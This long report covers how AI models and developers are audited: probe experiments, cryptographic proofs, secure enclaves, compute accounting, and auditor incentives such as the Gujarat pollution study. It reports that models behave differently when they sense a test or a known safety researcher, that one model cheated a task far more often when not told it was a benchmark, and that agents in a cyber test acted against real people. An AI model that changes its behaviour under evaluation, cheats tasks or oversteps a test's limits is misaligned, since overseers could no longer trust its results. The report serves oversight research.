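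Goyal and colleagues measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained for an audit task. They varied three resources: how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations between input and answer. The researchers recorded the best performance for each combination, which showed how much of one resource could make up for a lack of another.

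The probes' three tasks were to estimate the gap in a model's average predictions for two groups, detect answers that a developer had doctored, and detect lies by language models. For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries or transcripts | A larger probe |
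|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap (1,650 small models) | Cuts the error by 1–3 percentage points | Cuts the error by 4–10 points if the probe is fairly large | Cuts the error by 2–10 points |
| Detect a doctored answer (1,500 small models) | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect a lie (four language models) | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 and each further one at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

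A fairness gap is a difference between average answers, so an auditor measuring one mostly needs more answers. More answers alone don't help detect the kind of doctoring used in the experiment, where the developer replied to a query with the model's response to a similar input. A probe given only the answer could do no better than chance, however many queries it had, because the word "approved" doesn't show which application it belongs to. The hidden layer nearest the input was useful because it still held details of the input. Canaries are another way to detect doctored answers.

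In the lie detection task, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an average score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without one. One layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98. An auditor might therefore be able to accept a single layer from a company that refuses to share everything. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, and a real auditor won't know in advance what kind of lie to train for. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these unfamiliar lies, and on one kind extra access made them worse.

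The small models in the first two tasks had only five input features, and the lies came from a benchmark, so the numbers are only a rough guide to frontier audits. None of the tasks involved finding an undisclosed model.

Researchers have also compared levels of access in an "auditing game", in which they plant a problem in a model and challenge teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. With so few teams and one planted objective, differences in skill could also explain part of the result.

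### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if the company wants an honest result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

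A model can consider whether it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. To find cases where the thought made a difference, Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged whether signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. They found such a connection in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust their confidence in the results.

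One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative and measured the line's effect in only one environment.

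Test awareness limits what an auditor can conclude. An auditor who sees no bad behaviour in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, provided the runs are representative of ordinary use. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the runs, only 12 runs are free of that suspicion, and with those alone the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 22%. This is the pessimistic reading, since the other 288 runs still count if awareness doesn't change the behaviour in question. An auditor who can't establish that it doesn't should report how the model behaved in tests without promising that customers will see the same behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models are likely to be better at concealing their awareness, which would make the problem harder to detect as models improve.

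Transluce found that models also react to who is asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude models with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and the rest were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The largest shifts came with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Her name and email address lowered Claude's confidence by 5 percentage points. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

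The reasoning traces of newer models seldom show this. In these tests, the user's identity came up in 64% of traces from the older GLM-4.6, but in fewer than 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, not how well they performed dangerous tasks. Still, an email address ending in the name of a well-known safety organisation distinguishes an auditor from ordinary users. The auditor could repeat some tests under ordinary identities and compare the results.

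Chiodo goes further and wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it detects no sign of being watched, for instance from records of real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of past use don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need tests to explore situations that haven't happened yet, and records of real use to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

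### What companies object to

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Auditors who work for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Other industries handle similar secrets by letting outsiders read documents in a supervised room and giving them accounts that expire. Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that sees sensitive records and passes on only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version for AI, in which part of the audit team examines the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For the model itself, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis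 they like through a controlled connection that doesn't let them copy the weights.

Real incidents support the security objection. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet. Auditors therefore need secure test environments as much as companies do. But if the company hosts the environment, it may be able to watch the auditor's queries.

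Some safeguards make omissions harder to find. *Expanding External Access* mentions the common security rule of giving outsiders only the information they need for their role. That works if the auditor decides what is necessary, but if the company decides, it can use the rule to withhold anything awkward. The same paper suggests that companies save staff time by appointing one person to deal with the auditor. This makes scheduling easier, but the auditor should talk to other staff too.

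Transcripts may contain customers' personal conversations, so the auditor could search them on the company's machines and take away only the relevant passages, with names removed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. If the company controls the AI, the summaries are no more reliable than the company's own statements. They are better evidence if the auditor chooses the tool and checks a random sample of summaries against the originals.

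The last objection is that nobody could read everything. Even after the first pass, Anthropic's wider search left far too many transcripts for people to read. An auditor can search with AI and use interviews to learn where to look. But Anthropic's first search also relied on AI and missed some transcripts, which is a reason for auditors to test such searches on cases they already know about.

### What a refusal means

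Financial auditors have rules for when a company still refuses, set out in the IAASB's *ISA 705* and the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. If they can't get enough evidence, they must qualify their opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. Under *AS 3105*, they should ordinarily decline when the client imposes a significant restriction. Neither standard tells auditors to presume that the missing records are bad. To issue an "adverse opinion", which states that the accounts are wrong, they need evidence of serious misstatement.

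Courts can go further and draw an adverse inference, presuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. In an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals, which is closer to this rule than to the accounting standards.

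How much an auditor should infer from a refusal of access depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose 5% of companies are hiding a violation, and 60% of those refuse. If 10% of honest companies also refuse, for example to protect trade secrets, only 24% of the refusing companies are hiding a violation. If a clean team and a secure room persuade most of those honest companies to agree, so that only 1% of honest companies refuse, the figure rises to 76%. Good safeguards therefore make a refusal stronger evidence that a company is hiding a violation.

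A real refusal can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which caused concern within the British government. UK AISI then tested the later Mythos 5.2 before release, so Anthropic had not stopped cooperating altogether. An auditor could fairly have declined to give any assurance about Mythos 5.1, but would have gone too far in treating the refusal as proof that the model was dangerous.

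## Can cryptographic proofs and hardware records replace a company's word?

A company that refuses an auditor access may have a legitimate secret to protect, such as a model's weights. Cryptography sometimes lets a company prove a claim without revealing the secret, and special hardware can keep records that the company cannot easily alter. AAL-4 audits would rely heavily on both, but every such tool still requires the auditor to take something on trust.

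### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

The lender in the private retrieval example used a commitment to lock in its 2,000 answers without revealing them. To commit to a file, a company combines it with a random number and runs the result through a hash function, which outputs a short string of characters. The auditor keeps the string, and the company cannot later find a different file that produces the same string.

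Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old record changes every later hash. If the auditor receives the latest hash every day, the company cannot rewrite January's records in March without the auditor noticing. Hashing is fast, so it adds negligible computing time.

Such a log shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but the entry may have been false from the start. A log would have stopped the invented developer's managers from altering old score sheets, but they could still have committed to a register that listed only twelve models on the day they started using a thirteenth.

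### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind auditor holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a company says they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the company whether she swapped them. A bluffing company would guess right half the time, so it would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. If the company passes, she is convinced that the colours differ, without learning which ball is red.

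To prove something about an AI model, a company commits to the weights and writes the model's calculations as a huge set of equations. The auditor then makes random checks that the company can pass reliably only if its hidden numbers satisfy the equations. This way, an insurer could prove that its secret model decided 95% of a set of test claims correctly.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. With its system, ZkAudit, a company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The company can then answer an auditor's questions about either, with a proof for each answer. Checking 1,020 photographs of flowers for copyrighted images cost $108 in computing time. Testing whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular title cost $10.59, and retraining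 the recommender to see how different inputs would have changed it cost $8,456. For comparison, the paper cites an average of $13 million for a large US company's financial audit.

The models were tiny, though. The largest image model had about 3.5 million parameters (weights), and proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds. Proofs of training take a lot of computation because they have to cover every step. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took 882 seconds per step for a model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving a training run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

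In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the work of proving how a model was trained by proving only how well the finished model does on text that the auditor chooses. They estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the result in under half a second. They timed the main operations separately on made-up data and added up the results, so a complete proof may take longer. Each proof covers 512 tokens, or about a page of text. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 proofs would keep one graphics chip busy for about 36 hours.

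*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. It proposes a faster check, in which the company commits to all the intermediate numbers in the calculation and then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. This takes the company milliseconds but gives the auditor less certainty than a full proof.

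| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | One training step on one image | Up to 328 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | One run of a finished model | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds (estimate) |

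The largest of these models is still small by the standards of frontier developers, whose models can have trillions of parameters.

Olive Franzese and colleagues designed OATH, a system described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), to save time by proving only some of a model's answers. The company answers customers as usual but also signs and commits to each answer. The auditor later uses zero-knowledge proofs to spot-check whether the company used the right model and treated different groups fairly. Because the checks cover real customers' queries, the company cannot pass by preparing special answers for an audit. *FairZK* (2025), which presents a competing system, reports that an OATH proof on a standard census dataset takes at least 0.96 seconds. Models for that kind of data are far smaller than language models.

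### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and uses a key derived from those numbers to sign a report, called an attestation, which contains a hash of each piece of software the enclave is running. An auditor can compare the hashes with those of code she has already inspected. If they match, she sends in her test questions, the company sends in its model, and the enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down.

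Enclaves slow the computer down by less than 5%, so they can handle much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial was useful practice in working together, but it was much too small to show that the method would suit an audit of a frontier model.

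A test with real secrets followed in 2026, when Google DeepMind put its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI tested it with unpublished questions about topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret set. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

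The technical report is more cautious. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The set-up therefore protects well against questions accidentally leaking into training data, but the auditors still relied on Google not to cheat.

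Anyone who physically controls a machine may be able to defeat its enclave. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, and could use them to undermine Nvidia's protections too. *TEE Anchor* (2026) warns that an attacker with physical access could forge attestations, making work on a compromised machine appear to come from a trustworthy one. A frontier developer has this access to its own data centres. An auditor who suspects deception should therefore prefer an enclave in a building that the developer doesn't control.

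### What a valid proof leaves out

A company can mislead an auditor with a mathematically valid proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that knows the audit questions in advance. It makes up training data so that the model will do well on those questions and badly on others, then trains the model honestly on that data. In one experiment, the company could prove that its model was over 99% accurate on the audit data, although the model scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published proof systems examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. OATH, which Franzese-McLaughlin helped to design, was not.

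The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before the auditor chooses fresh questions. Liang and colleagues use this order in their method. The auditor also has to keep replacing the questions, because the company learns them during the audit.

A proof about one model doesn't show that customers get the same model. To show that, the company would have to link its answers to the commitment the auditor checked, using either further proofs or attestations from the chips that produced those answers. Google and Amazon sell enclaves to cloud customers, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that their main services for running AI models don't offer this kind of attestation.

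A proof also cannot establish that the company's inputs were genuine. A company could prove that it had correctly counted the 12 safety incidents in a log even if staff had left out 30 others. Valid proofs about twelve models would provide no information about a thirteenth running on other hardware.

### Compute accounting

To look for the thirteenth model, an auditor can account for how the company used its chips, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. It declares 180,000 chip-days of training, 90,000 of answering customers, and 10,000 of repairs and idle time. It then has to explain the remaining 20,000. According to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, training GPT-3, OpenAI's best model in 2020, would take an H100 about 3,640 days at full efficiency, so the unexplained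 chip-days would be enough for five training runs of that size.

A dishonest company could close the gap on paper by recording secret training as customer service. The auditor therefore needs evidence of what the chips actually did. Shavit proposes to get it as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. It stores a hash of the snapshot where the company cannot alter it.
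2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For every hash, the company has to produce a transcript of training that would have led to those weights. Inspectors test the transcript without repeating the whole run, which would cost as much as the original.

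Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that a company couldn't secretly stockpile them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which should make new ones easier to track.

The scheme is good at finding very large secret training runs because inspectors only need to find one chip from the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that a chip in the secret run has taken one in the past month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run, and 60 inspections a year have about a 90% chance. The scheme is impractical for small runs, since inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year to have the same chance of exposing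 a run that uses only ten.

Shavit acknowledges other unsolved problems with the design. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. The software on the chip also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. That is a serious weakness, because a company planning to cheat would use the exempt chips. Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme.

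More recent designs are meant to work with existing chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes fitting existing data centres with network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. Computers supplied by both sides would then repeat some of the work and compare the results with what the taps recorded. If a company had disguised training as answering customers' requests, the results shouldn't match the recordings.

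Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of this kind on one rack of Nvidia chips. Its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site, run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo believes that verifying rules on AI development is possible, but it has an interest in saying so. The results from Lucid's site will be better evidence, though neither project can find undeclared data centres.

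### Verification between rival states

An AI company has a limited budget for cheating its auditor, but a government may not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a government might spend billions of dollars on evading checks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries don't trust each other. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

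*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Brundage co-wrote, concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that learned to forge chip reports would still have to fool the separate devices and keep its engineers quiet. The combination is therefore more robust than any single method, provided that no one trick can defeat several at once.

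*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies workable ways to verify some agreements, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It offers much less hope of verifying detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where states would be reluctant to allow inspections.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Records that show whether a state has trained a forbidden model may also show how quickly it can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. If the state withholds data for this reason, its rival remains uncertain and asks for more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI worsens the problem by letting inspectors infer more from the same records.

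Daley also points out that technology cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. With zero-knowledge proofs, an inspection could reveal fewer secrets, but the governments would still have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept.

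Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can fit quickly to existing data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that states could not be confident in the results without significant progress on a list of research problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says that enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators or treaty inspectors could depend on them. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. He thinks that is too long for AI, and recommends short rounds of joint testing that start before governments have fixed their negotiating positions.

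Some of this disagreement comes from different goals. Confirming that a known data centre did the work its owner declared may be feasible fairly soon, because engineers can add taps without replacing the chips. Ruling out a secret data centre is harder and would depend on chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers. The checks would also have to be fast because, as Daley points out, detecting a forbidden training run after the state has copied the finished model is too late to serve as a warning.

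## What if the auditor is the weak point?

Hardware records and surprise visits help only if the auditor reports what they reveal. Suppose the invented developer's auditor finds the thirteenth model. The developer pays the auditor $1 million a year and can hire someone else next year. The auditor could report that staff used an untested model for six weeks, or call the register "substantially complete" and raise the matter privately. A report that called the register "substantially complete" would mislead its readers even if everyone at the company had told the auditor the truth.

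An auditor who takes no fee can come under similar pressure. A non-profit evaluator needs the company's goodwill to see the next model before release, and METR admitted that it held back somewhat for this reason in its pilot with four developers. An auditor's employees may hope to work for the company one day, or have friends there. At worst, the auditor colludes with the company and invents results.

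### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have needed a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

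None of this worked well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry went to court to get rid of the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up, but the court kept them.

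The researchers and the regulator then tested a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
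3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the re-checks showed them to be.

The agency also re-checked some plants that had stayed in the old system, which let the researchers measure how often auditors there gave false results. In 29% of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were breaking the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

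The new system reduced false "compliant" readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The audits could reduce pollution only because the regulator was willing to punish plants when it had good evidence.

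Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest people.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment meant that a plant could no longer replace a strict auditor. The higher fee meant auditors would lose more income if the regulator took away their certificates, and the re-checks made losing them more likely. If the agency chose plants independently, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have had an 89% chance of a re-check at one or more of them. Duflo and colleagues also offer evidence from outside the randomised comparison that pay for accuracy itself helped.

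Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Anyone who copies only the central pool should therefore not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

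Most AI audits resemble the old system in Gujarat, because the developer chooses the auditor and can decline to invite it back. A group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum has tried to protect evaluators with a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

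Rules like these exclude the most obvious conflicts. Arthur Andersen, for instance, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. But many of Gujarat's auditors could have passed a test of financial dependence, because a team with 15 plants would have received only about 7% of its fees from each. Every plant wanted a lenient report, however, so a team with a reputation for strictness could lose most of its business. AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients, and an evaluator that the half-dozen largest developers all considered difficult would have almost nobody left to evaluate.

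Developers could instead pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could set it up with money from its founding members. It argues that philanthropy, which has filled the funding gap so far, is too unpredictable and small. A common fund would make an auditor's income less dependent on any one developer. However, auditors would still have a reason to avoid offending developers if the industry controlled the fund or each developer could pick its own auditor.

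The people who rely on an audit could also pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Insurers and large customers could commission AI audits, though each would have to persuade the developer to give the auditor access. A government could charge developers a levy and hire the auditors itself, and it wouldn't need a developer's agreement if it also had the power to demand access.

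Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor, regardless of who pays. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit a developer and one of them is lenient. If the developer chooses, it can hire the lenient firm every year, while a random draw would select that firm one year in five on average. If the draw picks two firms to work separately, at least one will be strict. The developer would need a right to object to a firm with ties to a competitor, with a limit on how often it could object.

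Assigning auditors at random will be harder for AI than it was for factories. Measuring smoke takes much the same skills at every plant, but an auditor who knows one developer's training systems may need months to learn another's. There are also very few qualified auditors, and choosing at random from a pool of two or three would achieve little.

### Oversight, rotation and second opinions

Brundage and colleagues want an overseer for AI auditors modeled on the PCAOB, which decides who may audit US listed companies, inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine them. The PCAOB's inspections resemble Gujarat's re-checks but are less direct, because inspectors mostly read the auditor's files rather than recount the company's stock. An overseer of AI auditors could do better by rerunning a random sample of the auditor's tests. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model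 that the auditor tested, because otherwise an update could cause a difference in the results.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors now does the hiring. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

An overseer can also have disloyal staff. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, who brought confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG partners used the lists to revise their files before the inspections. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over the use of the lists and cheating in training exams. Gujarat's re-checks would have been much less useful if the auditors had known in advance which sites would be re-checked.

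A ban on hiring between developers and auditors would prevent some of these problems but deprive auditors of much of their expertise. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, and experience like hers helps an auditor understand what a developer's staff are describing. Waiting periods are a compromise. Under US law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked at the firm and took part in the company's audit within the past year. AI auditors could adopt a similar rule for staff who leave to join a company they have just audited.

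Rotation is another way to stop an auditor from getting too comfortable. During the Sarbanes-Oxley debate, three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A departing auditor has less to lose by being critical, and knows that its successor may find whatever it overlooked. But Gujarat's old system already required rotation through the three-year limit, and auditors still gave false readings. The plants also chose the next auditor, so a firm that wanted new clients had to stay popular with them. For AI auditors, rotation would also mean starting again with unfamiliar systems every few years.

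### When some of the auditors collude

A company that can't choose its auditor might bribe one, or place a friendly organisation among several auditors. Biswas and colleagues study this threat in fairness audits that count yes-or-no decisions. They start from the problem that one auditor may not have enough realistic test questions. Hospitals, employers and civil society groups each have some, but they can't simply pool them because the questions can contain sensitive data.

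Auditors can pool their counts. Each auditor puts its own questions to the model and shares four numbers: how many questions concerned group A, how many of those got a positive decision, and the same two figures for group B. Adding up the counts gives the same result as one auditor asking all the questions.

The weakness is that nobody can check anyone else's counts. Suppose honest auditors test 1,000 comments about Christians and 1,000 about Muslims, and the model flags 70 of the first group and 300 of the second as toxic, a gap of 23 percentage points. If a colluding auditor then falsely claims to have tested another 2,000 comments about Muslims with none flagged, the rate for Muslims falls from 30% to 10% and the gap shrinks to three points. In the paper's simulation of this attack, two colluders among 22 auditors were enough to make a model with a gap of about 23 points look fair.

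The usual defence is to ignore auditors whose numbers are far from everyone else's. That works badly here because honest auditors may serve very different people. When the researchers gave 20 honest auditors very uneven sets of comments, many measured a gap in the wrong direction. Removing the outliers would have thrown out evidence from honest auditors.

The proposed system, called Auditopus, compares each auditor with its own past. The audit runs in rounds, with a fixed number of questions per auditor in each, so nobody can swamp the total with one huge report. An honest auditor draws its questions at random from the same set each time, so its rates stay fairly steady. A colluder who keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the honest ones will show sudden changes. The system measures how far each new report departs from the auditor's earlier ones, in standard deviations, and calls the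 largest departure S. The report then counts with a weight of

1 / (1 + S)².

A report one standard deviation from what the auditor's record predicts has a weight of 1/4, and a report four standard deviations away has a weight of 1/25. Honest reports also lose some weight because they vary by chance, but much less.

The researchers tested the system on two datasets with two language models. On average, it reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% compared with no defence, and by at least 62% compared with existing ways of discounting outliers. Even when 49% of the auditors were colluding, the system never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. Models just over the limit were the hardest to catch, because a small shift can change the verdict.

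These results depend on generous assumptions. They assume that colluders work with the company but not with each other, although a company working with three auditors could easily coordinate them. They also assume that the organisers approve every auditor in advance, so one colluder can't join under ten names. Finally, they assume that the company can't tell auditors' questions from those of ordinary users, since otherwise it could doctor its answers. The system looks for changes in an auditor's reports, so a colluder who invented plausible rates at the start and stuck to them would be harder to detect. The limit on questions per round would still restrict how much harm that colluder could do.

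Frontier audits can rarely be reduced to four numbers per auditor, so developers can't use the formula for most of them. Overseers might still be able to compare an auditor with its own record, for example by looking into an evaluator whose standards suddenly loosened for one client.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff, could see far more than visiting auditors but would also spend every day with the people they assess. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such teams for every frontier developer. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and he saw embedded evaluators as the key to verifying that they had done so. Anthropic committed to the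 idea immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies.

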